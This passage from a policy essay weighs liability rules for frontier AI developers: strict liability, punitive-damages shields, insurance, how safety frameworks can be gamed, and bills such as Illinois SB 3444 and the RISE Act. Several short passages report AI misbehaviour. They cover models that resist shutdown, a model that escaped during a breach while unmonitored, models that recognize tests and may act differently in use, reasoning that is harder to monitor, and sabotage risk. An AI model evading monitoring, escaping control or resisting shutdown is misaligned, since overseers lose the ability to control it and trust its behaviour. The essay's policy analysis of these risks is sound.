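Weil and Trout disagree about punitive damages, but both would make developers strictly liable for at least some of the harm their models cause. The economic argument for strict liability concerns ordinary compensation. If a developer pays for all the harm it causes, it will take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. A court only has to measure the harm, not decide how much testing was reasonable. This matters when outsiders can't see or judge many of the developer's precautions.

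A negligence rule can also let people do too much of a risky activity, even if courts apply it perfectly. Shavell distinguishes how carefully someone does something from how much of it they do. A driver who takes due care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, and so may drive too much. Similarly, a developer who takes due care may release too many models, or release them too soon.

Suppose a release would earn $300 million after all ordinary costs, and reasonable safeguards would cost $50 million but leave a 1% chance of $40 billion in harm, or $400 million in expected harm. Under negligence, the developer adds the safeguards, owes nothing and expects to make $250 million. Under strict liability, it expects to lose $150 million, so it holds the model back until it finds a way to make it safer. Strict liability gives the better result if the $300 million is the whole benefit of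 the release, but waiting could be a mistake if users or the public would gain far more than the developer earns.

Van der Merwe and colleagues raise that worry, since AI may bring large benefits that developers can't charge for. Weil replies that governments can reward those benefits directly, with grants, tax credits or prizes, instead of giving developers a hidden subsidy by letting them impose risks on strangers. Weil adds that negligence law requires only established precautions, while strict liability gives developers a reason to invent new ones. This argument is strong because nobody yet knows how to make the most capable AI systems reliably safe.

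The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to adopt strict liability for AI on their own, at least if they see AI as socially useful (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*). By October 2026, strict liability was gaining support as a policy, but Kahn warns that it could curtail open-source AI and push developers to take over their customers' lines of business.

A punitive-damages shield would weaken deterrence less under strict liability than under negligence. Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove negligence, so p, the probability that a developer is held liable for harm it causes, would rise toward 1, and compensatory damages alone would deter well for any harm the developer could afford. Under negligence, some victims of careless developers will collect nothing, and a shield would remove one of the few things that makes up for the lost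 deterrence.

### When punitive damages deter too much

Supporters of a shield can also argue that punitive damages make companies too cautious. Suppose an accident would cause $1 billion in harm, everyone would know who caused it, and an $8 million precaution would cut its probability from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution prevents $5 million in expected harm, so it isn't worth buying. But if the developer expects a jury to double its damages, the precaution saves it $10 million in expected damages, so it buys the precaution and society is $3 million worse off. The same pressure could keep a useful model off the market or raise its price.

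Mistakes by courts can also make companies too cautious. A company that isn't sure how a court will judge its care may take more than is reasonable to protect itself from a wrong verdict. Shavell notes that damages above the actual harm can make this problem worse.

These arguments are sound for accidents that a developer can pay for and can't hide. They are weak in the trillion-dollar example, where the safeguards are worth $5 billion to society but only $250 million to the developer, so its incentive to adopt them is one-twentieth of what it should be.

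Customers provide some deterrence themselves, because a business will switch to a competitor if its AI system keeps making expensive mistakes. A shield should therefore do less harm where the victims are customers who can judge the risk. Liability matters most for strangers like the families in the convention center, who never chose the model and had no way to avoid it.

### Regulation in place of punishment

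A shield would also weaken deterrence less if regulation already made developers careful. Shavell, who has compared regulation with liability since 1984, thinks the choice between them depends on the circumstances. Liability works well when companies understand their own risks better than the government does, because it leaves them to choose the precautions. Regulation works better when a company couldn't pay for the harm, or when victims would have trouble tracing the harm to the company. Frontier AI gives reasons for both, since developers know far more than regulators about the risks and could cause more harm than they could pay for.

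Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson argued in 1990 that regulation and liability can work better together than either does alone. When companies can't predict how much care a court will demand, some take too little, and a regulatory minimum can correct that while liability encourages them to do more. Van der Merwe and colleagues take the same view of AI. Weil, who would put liability first, accepts some regulation but insists it should not displace tort suits.

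Existing framework laws are a poor substitute for punitive damages because developers choose their own thresholds and the fines are small. If following their own frameworks shielded developers from punitive damages, those with weak frameworks would face very little pressure from either the frameworks or the threat of punitive damages. The case for a shield would be stronger if an agency set demanding standards and enforced them.

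Even then, the shield could stop safety practices from improving. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that tying protection to a standard weakens the incentive to do more than the standard requires. They still think such shields might balance innovation with responsibility. But their worry is serious while so much about AI safety remains unknown. A developer that discovered a better test would have less reason to adopt it if the old test already protected the developer from punitive damages.

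### Insurance

Insurance can make a company pay for risk long before an accident. If an insurer charges more for a dangerous model, the developer saves money each year by making the model safer. But judgment-proof companies have little reason to insure themselves fully, because much of the coverage would be for losses they could never pay. For this reason, several writers on AI liability, including Weil and Trout, would make insurance mandatory.

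The insurance available is small compared with the damage from the worst disasters. In 2024 Weil put the practical limit of a policy at around $10 billion. Trout estimates that a company could get no more than about $20 billion, even with several large policies. If the developer worth $50 billion also carried $20 billion in insurance, the safeguards in the trillion-dollar example would save it $350 million instead of $250 million, which still isn't enough for it to buy them.

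*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists the usual conditions for insuring a risk, including that insurers can assess the likelihood and severity of losses and that the maximum loss is limited. Catastrophic AI risk meets these conditions poorly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that rare, severe events could dominate expected losses from AI agents if companies do little to control them. Trout says existing policies would almost certainly exclude losses from warlike acts, radiation and failures of critical infrastructure. Some states forbid insurance against punitive damages, so a developer there would have to pay any near-miss award from its own funds.

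Insurers may still reduce risk by monitoring the companies they cover. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, describes how nuclear insurers send engineers to inspect plants. Members of one insurance mutual must also join an industry safety institute. The institute once helped get a utility's senior executives fired by sharing warnings the executives had ignored. Trout wants the same arrangement for AI developers, with compulsory insurance and strict but capped liability. A cap need not make developers less careful if it is well above what they could pay. Trout suspects that raising the cap far beyond $200 billion would mostly lead AI companies to build less, without making what they build safer.

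Weil rejects the nuclear model because engineers know how to make reactors safe, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. Other critics have found insurers underpricing risks to win business, encouraging policyholders to comply superficially, and even helping them hide information. The nuclear precedent is encouraging, but a few AI developers competing to release new models may not behave like electric utilities.

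By 2025 Trout, now at a company that underwrites AI risk, had come to think that inability to pay was not the industry's main problem. Trout guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. The race for market share and the founders' own optimism seem more important. This is only an intuition, but it gives some reason to doubt that punitive damages would restrain these companies.

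### What researchers have measured

The best evidence that liability affects safety comes from companies that couldn't pay full damages. The studies of environmental harm that Trout reviews strongly suggest that companies take more risks when bankruptcy limits what they can lose. Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of drilling found that requiring insurance improved environmental outcomes. These findings support the reasoning in the trillion-dollar example, although the risks of drilling are far more familiar than those of developing AI.

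The evidence from consumer products is mixed. Some studies found that more liability had little or no effect on safety, and in a 1993 study, Viscusi and Michael Moore found that it could either encourage or discourage innovation. Liability may have little effect on safety because companies already want to keep their customers and protect their reputations. Applying that result to a disaster whose victims are not the company's customers would be rash.

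Punitive damages are hard to study because they are rare. In 1998 Viscusi compared states that allow them with states that don't and found no sign that punitive damages made companies safer. The finding favors a shield, but only modestly. Companies that sell the same product nationwide have little reason to make it less safe in the few states without punitive damages, so comparing states could miss a deterrent effect.

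## How a developer could follow its framework and still take gross risks

If following its own framework shielded a developer from punitive damages, the developer could qualify by making its models safer or by writing a framework that was easy to follow. Writing an easy framework would game the shield, because the developer could meet the condition without reducing the risk. This doesn't require lying, so a fraud exception would not cover it.

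Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) left the safeguards for much more capable future models largely undefined, and some of them looked impossible for one company to achieve. When Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy, it said it could have defined these safeguards in a way that made compliance easy, but that this "would undermine the intended spirit of the RSP." It openly changed the commitment instead. A company that could avoid billions of dollars in punitive damages by complying would have more reason to choose the easy definition.

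None of the three state framework laws shields developers from punitive damages, so developers did not have that reason to word their current frameworks loosely. The wording still leaves plenty of room for a developer to follow its framework and take gross risks.

### High or vague thresholds

A developer can set a threshold so high that no model it plans to release will reach it. If the original threshold in the convention-center example had been 95 instead of 60, the model that scored 68 would have needed no extra safeguards, and the leaders would not have had to raise the threshold after seeing the score.

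Vague wording has much the same effect and attracts less attention. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company may release a model that has reached a dangerous capability level if it judges that safeguards have brought the remaining risk to "an acceptable level." The framework lists considerations for that judgment, such as how well the safeguards work, but gives no numerical threshold, and it says that the company's assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis." xAI's framework, as METR quoted it in December 2025, contains numerical thresholds that the company "may utilize," and Amazon committed itself to "appropriate safeguards."

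OpenAI's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk is no firmer. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the April 2025 version is better than the original, but that OpenAI did not state how sure it must be that its safeguards work, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment."

Suppose a model helped kill 120 people, and a court had to decide whether its developer had sufficiently minimized the risk. The developer would say that it had judged the risk sufficiently minimized at the time. If the court deferred to that judgment, it would nearly always find that the developer had complied with its framework. Otherwise, the court would have to consider much the same questions as in a trial about recklessness, so the shield would not simplify the trial.

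But precise thresholds are hard to write. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one for automating AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. If effective computing power normally grows 9-fold in a year, then at double the pace it would grow about 81-fold (9 × 9), because two years of progress would happen in one.

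Anthropic has had to clarify this threshold twice. In April 2026 it explained that it meant the speed of progress, not the productivity of researchers. In July it added that a steady or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. If progress from other sources stopped and AI tools fully replaced it, the pace would stay at 9-fold and this part of the threshold would not be met, although AI would be producing much of the progress. Anthropic says it wants to detect when AI begins to improve itself at an accelerating rate, which "has proven difficult to operationalize." That reason is sensible, but the change also narrowed a trigger for some of the company's strongest commitments.

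Biology poses a similar problem. According to Anthropic, its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because stronger models arrive before such studies finish. Anthropic says it has applied the safeguards when in doubt.

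Some developers therefore write vague thresholds because they cannot write clearer ones. But a court would have trouble telling them apart from developers that could have been clearer and chose not to be.

### Changing the framework before a release

The table lists the main revisions by the three leading developers since the spring of 2025.

| Date | Developer | What changed | Developer's reason |
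|---|---|---|---|
| April 15, 2025 | OpenAI | Moved manipulation out of the framework; allowed weaker requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model first | A sharper focus on the risks that matter most |
| May 14, 2025 | Anthropic | Stopped requiring its main security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders | Insider theft added little to the risks at that level |
| September 22, 2025 | Google DeepMind | Added harmful manipulation and models that resist shutdown | New threats |
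| February 24, 2026 | Anthropic | Replaced a commitment to hold back unsafe models with company plans and recommendations for the industry | Ambiguous thresholds, slow governments, and safeguards that one company could not achieve alone |
| April 17, 2026 | Google DeepMind | Added lower thresholds for "significant" harm; raised the security standard for misuse risks | To manage some risks at a lower level of capability |
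| July 8, 2026 | Anthropic | Narrowed its threshold for automated AI research | Earlier wording left hard cases open |
| August 18, 2026 | OpenAI | Announced a coming revision; extended monitoring of training and tests | The Hugging Face breach and the abilities of its Astra model |

Some of these changes made the frameworks stricter. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision as a response to new threats, including models that might try to stop people from modifying them. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a GovAI staff member, presents the next version as a further improvement, partly because it calls for background checks on staff with sensitive access. A shield should not penalize a developer for revisions like these.

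OpenAI's April 2025 revision is harder to classify. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described it as introducing stronger requirements and clearer guidance. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had dropped an earlier rule against releasing any model that posed more than a "medium risk." That change is smaller than it sounds, because OpenAI used to grade the risk that remained after safeguards and now grades what a model can do before safeguards are applied. But the timing looks suspicious, because OpenAI published the revision right before releasing its o3 model, as the blogger Zvi noted in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*.

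Anthropic's May 2025 change raises the same question. The company had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers its security standard had to stop. It then amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders in general, and put the standard into effect for its newest models the same month. It reasoned that a biological catastrophe would probably require many people to have access to an unguarded model, and that this is more likely to result from someone bypassing the safeguards than from an employee stealing the model. The argument is plausible, but the changelog doesn't show whether Anthropic would have met the earlier wording. If it would not have, it complied with its standard only because it had amended the footnote.

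The biggest change came in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had been a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry measures "unilaterally." It also describes the goals in its new Frontier Safety Roadmap as "not hard commitments."

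Zvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's rewrite of the policy broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that the company would not follow in practice, though it worried that other developers would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both may be right, but a shield based on compliance would treat both versions alike, so a developer could release a model that the old version would have required it to hold back and still receive full protection.

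Google DeepMind can relax its "alert thresholds," which are meant to warn it that a model may be approaching a dangerous capability level, without amending its framework. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company analyzes the risk. If it concludes that the risk is acceptable and the dangerous level is still distant, its response "may include updating the alert threshold." That is reasonable if the threshold was set too low, but the leaders who raised their threshold from 60 to 75 in the convention-center example at least had to publish a new framework and a justification.

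### When a competitor moves first

According to Fortune, OpenAI would even consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Under its own conditions, OpenAI would first confirm that the situation had changed, publicly acknowledge that it was adjusting its requirements, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

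Google DeepMind also considers competitors when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. It reasons that if other public models "are similarly capable and have few mitigations," its own release probably adds little risk. It can also judge its protection of the model weights adequate because that protection matches what other developers do. Meta's thresholds, as METR quotes them, depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that gave attackers only the same help as a rival's might never reach them.

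For models that cross the threshold for automated research, Anthropic promises to delay as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Neither promise applies if a single careless competitor is close behind. But if comparisons with competitors play a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve the decision.

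Judging each release by the risk it adds overlooks how small additions accumulate. Suppose the first unguarded model raises the yearly chance of a mass poisoning by 2 percentage points, and nine later models raise it by only 0.2 points each because attackers already have an alternative. Each of the nine later developers can truthfully call its contribution small, but together their models add 1.8 points, nearly as much as the first.

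Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, it loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier, and the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. That may justify a release, but it is a weaker reason to rule out punitive damages in advance. A developer could make the same argument to a jury, which could weigh it against what the developer's leaders knew.

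### Risks outside the framework

The simplest way to game a framework is to leave a risk out of it. Google DeepMind considers a model acceptable to develop and release if it has reached none of the listed capability levels. Zvi objects that OpenAI's framework applies only to specific, named dangers that someone can measure. A new kind of danger may be hard to measure because it is new.

Developers' frameworks cover different risks. According to METR in December 2025, Meta's framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but not AI systems acting outside human control. METR also listed cyber operations among the threats covered by Anthropic's May 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic's July 2026 RSP has capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and for automated research, but none for helping people carry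 out cyberattacks. Anthropic says it addresses other risks through its usage policy and other work, and wants to keep the RSP focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most. If a shield depended only on following the RSP, it would protect Anthropic even when its model had helped someone carry out a cyberattack.

Outside rules can lead a developer to cover a risk again after dropping it from its framework. When OpenAI removed manipulation from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said it would address the problem through its terms of service and by monitoring how people used its models. But the separate document that OpenAI published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements includes harmful manipulation as one of its four risk tiers. The likely reason is that Europe's code of practice for AI developers requires signatories to always assess four risks, including manipulation.

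The Hugging Face breach shows how a danger can arise where nobody has thought to take precautions. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its best models and on its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest. It had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. "For AI, you should expect the unexpected," said Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. The gap in monitoring does not prove that OpenAI broke its framework.

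### Passing the tests and missing the warning

In the second version of the convention-center attack, the developer ran every test in its framework and released the model despite the biologists' memo. Developers already know of weaknesses in real tests. One limitation listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that its models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. A model that behaves well because it has recognized a test may behave differently in use.

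A developer can also publish a warning beside a test result without the warning affecting that result. In September 2026 OpenAI classified Astra as its first model with "Critical" hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra's system card also reported a substantial decline in how well people can monitor the model by reading its written reasoning, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026).

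The capability thresholds in OpenAI's framework cover biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, so a model would not cross one just by becoming harder to monitor. To its credit, OpenAI published the finding, and it had already begun using detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as well as its written reasoning. A less careful developer could have followed the same framework without doing either.

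Anthropic took a warning seriously with Claude Opus 4.6. In February 2026 it concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but Anthropic (2026) admitted that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like." It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage people's work, although its policy required one only for models over the threshold. A shield based on compliance would have given Anthropic no more protection for publishing the report than for not publishing it.

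### How well developers have kept their commitments

Most of what is known about adherence comes from the developers themselves. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP and listed four lapses:

1. It finished one round of tests three days late.
2. It replaced some test tasks without updating the policy, although one reading of the policy required an update.
3. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts.
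4. It had not designed the tests in one area to show whether the model was still a safe distance below the threshold.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushing makes the tests worse.

The third lapse, the weak test, is the most serious because it can make a dangerous model look harmless. The first, a three-day delay, hardly matters. Compliance is a poor measure of risk, since a shield that demanded strict compliance would withdraw protection over the delay but protect a developer whose framework never called for good tests.

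Anthropic also grades its own progress on its roadmap. One goal was to build an internal method for getting around its safeguards that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of outside participants in its bug bounty program. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic reports that it met this goal in October 2026, nearly three months early, after comparing its automated system with bounties run between April and September. This may well be a real achievement, but Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result.

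Outside assessors mostly grade what developers write. The 2025 comparison that gave the median framework a score of about 18% used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. One criterion was whether a company had defined how much risk it would tolerate. A company could score well while ignoring its framework, or score badly while being very careful, so these grades are better evidence of whether a framework could support a shield than of whether the developer deserves one.

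### Paper programs in older fields

American law has long given companies credit for internal compliance programs. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the law professor Kimberly Krawiec reviewed this practice in fields including environmental, employment and securities law. Krawiec found little evidence that the programs reduce misconduct and argued that many are largely window dressing that lowers a company's liability without changing its behavior. If so, rewarding the programs deters too little misconduct and encourages companies to overspend on programs that don't work. The lack of evidence that the programs work makes them a poor basis for barring punitive damages, even though it doesn't prove that they fail.

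Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, argued in 1992 that employers respond to vague, weakly enforced civil rights laws by creating offices and written policies that signal compliance, whether or not they change who gets hired or promoted. *Kolstad* later gave employers credit for good-faith efforts to comply with such laws. *When Organizations Rule* (2011), by Edelman and colleagues, examined federal discrimination decisions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to structures such as grievance procedures without asking whether they worked. Judges were most likely to defer when plaintiffs had little power and when the case depended on something about the employer that the court could not observe directly.

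The findings concern employers, and some of their policies surely helped workers, but frontier AI developers operate under much the same conditions. The state laws leave the content of frameworks largely to developers, the fines are small, and a court can't easily observe how a laboratory tests its models.

A METR template that any developer could adapt suggests how little a compliant framework might achieve. METR updated it in November 2025, drawing mainly on the European code and also on California's law. In *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), METR writes that it does not believe the template "reduces risks to acceptable levels," and cautions that the template may not fully comply with the rules either.

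### Evidence that frameworks restrain developers

Frameworks have changed what some developers do. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first version. In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release, and put its largest planned run on hold. Its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework probably contributed to these steps, since it requires safeguards during development for a model with Critical abilities.

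On November 30, 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). A company interested only in appearances would be unlikely to give up the revenue from those releases, though competitive and political motives may also have played a part.

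Publishing a framework also exposes a developer to criticism and legal action. Critics could show exactly what Anthropic had dropped in February 2026 because both versions were public, and a state attorney general can now seek penalties from a company that breaks its framework or misreports its compliance. These pressures discourage the crudest gaming. But all the restraint so far came when vague wording gave developers no protection from punitive damages. A shield would change that, so their good behavior in 2026 is limited evidence of how they would write their frameworks afterward.

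### What an outside audit would catch

An auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its framework will find skipped tests and false reports, but most of the gaming described here involves no breach of the framework. An auditor who is also allowed to judge whether the framework is adequate could catch much more.

| Form of gaming | Audit of compliance only | Audit that also judges adequacy |
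|---|---|---|
| Threshold set too high | Misses it | Catches it if experts broadly agree on what is dangerous |
| Vague standard for safeguards | Confirms only that someone made the judgment | Can test the safeguards |
| Amendment before a release | Can establish whether the test result came first | Can also assess the reasons |
| Competitor clause | Can check that the rival model exists and that the developer met its own conditions | Can estimate the added risk, though only roughly |
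| Risk left out | Misses it | Catches known risks, but not ones nobody has imagined |
| Ignored warning | Misses it unless the framework covers staff warnings | Catches it with access to messages and employees |

Developers' voluntary arrangements are mostly of the weaker kind. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. This review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes." Its risk reports can receive a stronger review, in which reviewers with no financial interest in the company see a nearly complete version, judge the reasoning and publish their disagreements. Anthropic must arrange one only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks, or if a report covers a model over the automated-research threshold and its public version omits important information. Google DeepMind involves outside experts "as needed," and GovAI's staff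 member complains in the commentary that the company does not specify when, or what they would see.

Even a reviewer who can judge adequacy depends on what the company hands over. In the biologists' case, the test records would show only a properly run test and a low score. The reviewer would learn that laboratory questions were missing only by knowing the science well enough to notice, or by talking to the two biologists who wrote the memo.

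## Liability shields proposed for AI developers

Lawmakers and policy writers have already proposed liability shields for AI developers, but the best-known ones would do almost the opposite of a shield against punitive damages alone. They would protect a merely negligent developer from both compensatory and punitive damages, and leave a reckless developer liable for both.

### Illinois SB 3444

Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, filed Senate Bill 3444 on February 4, 2026. According to the synopsis in the General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" from its frontier model if the developer did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety and security protocol and a transparency report.

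A critical harm means death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. It must come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a human did it. The Hugging Face breach would not have qualified unless the damage had reached $1 billion.

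The protocol resembles a frontier safety framework. It must describe the developer's tests, risk thresholds, safeguards and security for model weights, though the developer may redact trade secrets. A developer could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing.

The bill's main route to immunity requires a developer to publish a protocol, but the bill has no measure to enforce that protocol (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). A developer that carelessly broke its own protocol could therefore still be immune. A shield that depended on following the protocol would at least not protect that developer.

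Suppose the developer in the convention-center example had published both documents and followed its framework, and that a jury that found the developer reckless would add $1.5 billion in punitive damages. The table shows what the developer would owe in total.

| What the jury finds | No special rule | SB 3444 | Punitive-damages shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $1.5 billion | Nothing | $1.5 billion |
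| Recklessness | $3 billion | $3 billion | $1.5 billion |

Under SB 3444, the families would recover nothing from the developer in the first version of the attack, where nobody had noticed the gap in the test. In the second version, where two senior people had read the biologists' memo, the bill would give the developer no protection if the jury found recklessness.

SB 3444 might even lead juries to find recklessness more often. Jurors who feel sorry for victims' families can compensate them under ordinary law by finding negligence, but under the bill they would have to find recklessness, which could also support punitive damages. The higher standard of proof for punitive damages would limit this effect in many states, but a developer that sought the bill's protection could still face more accusations of recklessness.

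OpenAI supported the bill. Caitlin Niedermeyer of its Global Affairs team testified that AI needs federal regulation to avoid "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements," and that state laws can help if they move toward a common federal system. A spokesperson said the approach reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. These are good reasons for Illinois to accept a safety document written for Europe or the federal government, but not for leaving the victims of a negligent developer uncompensated.

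Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability." The phrase overstates the protection, since a reckless developer would still be liable. Anthropic backed a different Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would require public safety and child protection plans and make developers liable for certain harms to children.

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that intent and recklessness are unusual standards for highly dangerous activities, where fault typically doesn't matter. Courts have not put AI in that category, but SB 3444 would still require victims to prove more than ordinary negligence law does. Weil, who has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability, objected that developers would get "near total protection" from liability for extreme events in return for meeting a very weak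 requirement.

The public seemed to agree with the critics. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, told Wired that 90% of people polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. But the poll is weak evidence about support for a punitive-damages shield, because people who reject a general exemption might still accept a narrower one.

According to PPC Land, by April Cunningham thought the final bill was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief, and said that Illinois would keep holding corporations responsible for negligence. The bill was then in a Senate committee with a deadline of April 24. SB 315, the frontier AI law that Illinois did enact in July, contains no liability shield.

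### Private certification

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary system in which private bodies that a government would authorize and oversee certify developers that meet "a heightened standard of care." A certified developer would not be liable in tort when users misused its models, unless it behaved recklessly.

Ball argues that traditional regulators are too slow for frontier AI, and that several private bodies could try different approaches and compete. Ball also proposes that these bodies oversee whole companies instead of individual models, because developers update models almost weekly. Courts would then have less trouble deciding which version of a framework applied to which version of a model.

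The plan would cover the convention-center attack, because the attackers misused the model. If the developer was certified and only negligent, the families could collect only from the attackers, who are very unlikely to have $1.5 billion. The plan would not cover the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI was running the agents itself and no user misused them.

If certifiers are strict, their outside check makes Ball's plan better than SB 3444. But developers would choose their certifier, so a lenient one could attract more business. Ball's plan includes safeguards against this "race to the bottom," and they would have to work well, because a lenient certifier could leave victims without compensation.

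In California, State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced a similar plan, SB 813, in 2025. In an early version, the attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would be an affirmative defense, which the defendant has to prove, against claims for personal injury or property damage. The defense would cover compensatory damages as well as punitive damages. Later that year, California enacted a separate AI bill, SB 53, without a liability shield.

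### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2081* (2025), would give developers immunity from civil liability for errors by AI products that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish certain documents before deployment and keep them up to date. The immunity would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct.

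The required documents would be a model card, which describes the product's data, tests, limits and safeguards, and a model specification. The developer would also have to give professionals clear information about known failures and suitable uses. It could withhold only trade secrets unrelated to safety and would have to justify each omission in writing, a stricter rule than SB 3444's.

The model card must be at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers." This makes it harder for one developer to publish an unusually poor card, but it would help little if the whole industry published poor ones.

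Suppose a doctor uses a model to calculate a dose, and the model's negligent design leads to an overdose. The patient could not collect from a developer that met the bill's conditions and would have to sue the doctor or hospital. The sponsor reasons in the bill's findings that professionals already have a duty to understand their tools, and that uncertainty about liability slows the use of helpful ones. That reasoning doesn't extend to the people in the convention center, who had no professional checking the model's work for them.

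The bill's rule on updates would be useful in other shields. A developer that discovers a serious new way its product can fail has 30 days to update its documents. If it misses the deadline, it loses immunity only for later harm that the omission causes, so it would keep its immunity after a harmless three-day delay. But the 30 days begin when the developer discovers the failure, so a developer that never looked for it would not face the deadline.

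The RISE Act would override state claims its immunity covers, but not claims based on fraud or knowing misrepresentation. It does not mention punitive damages, but an immune developer would owe neither punitive nor compensatory damages. According to PYMNTS, the Act would override less state law than a moratorium Congress was considering at the time, which would have barred states from regulating AI's design as well as liability for it. The American Institute of Physics tracking page *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no cosponsors and no action after the bill's introduction.

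### Bills that would expand liability

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, want to make AI companies easier to sue. Durbin argued that the threat of lawsuits would force companies to design for safety, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley. Their bill would let people sue in federal court over negligent design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous defects. Developers would be strictly liable for such defects.

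The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would treat compliance much as courts already do. A court could consider whether an AI product complied with a safety statute or regulation, but compliance "does not preclude as a matter of law" a finding that the product was defective. A product that violated an applicable safety rule would automatically count as defective with respect to the risks the rule addresses.

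SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so a plaintiff could argue that breaking a framework promise violated a safety statute and made the model defective. The developer would answer that SB 53 regulates companies, not products. If the plaintiff won that argument, developers would have a strong reason to promise less, because breaking a promise could decide the case against them, while keeping one would give them only some evidence in their favor.

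The AI LEAD Act doesn't mention punitive damages. It would let individuals seek "damages, restitution, or other compensation," and a court could read that wording as covering only compensatory damages. Victims could still seek punitive damages under state law, because the bill would override only conflicting state laws and would let states provide stronger protection.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model state bill, would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. Complying with a regulation, "voluntary standard or industry practice" would not by itself defeat liability. That wording would include frontier safety frameworks, even where no law required one. The bill also leaves other state claims and remedies in place and does not mention punitive damages.

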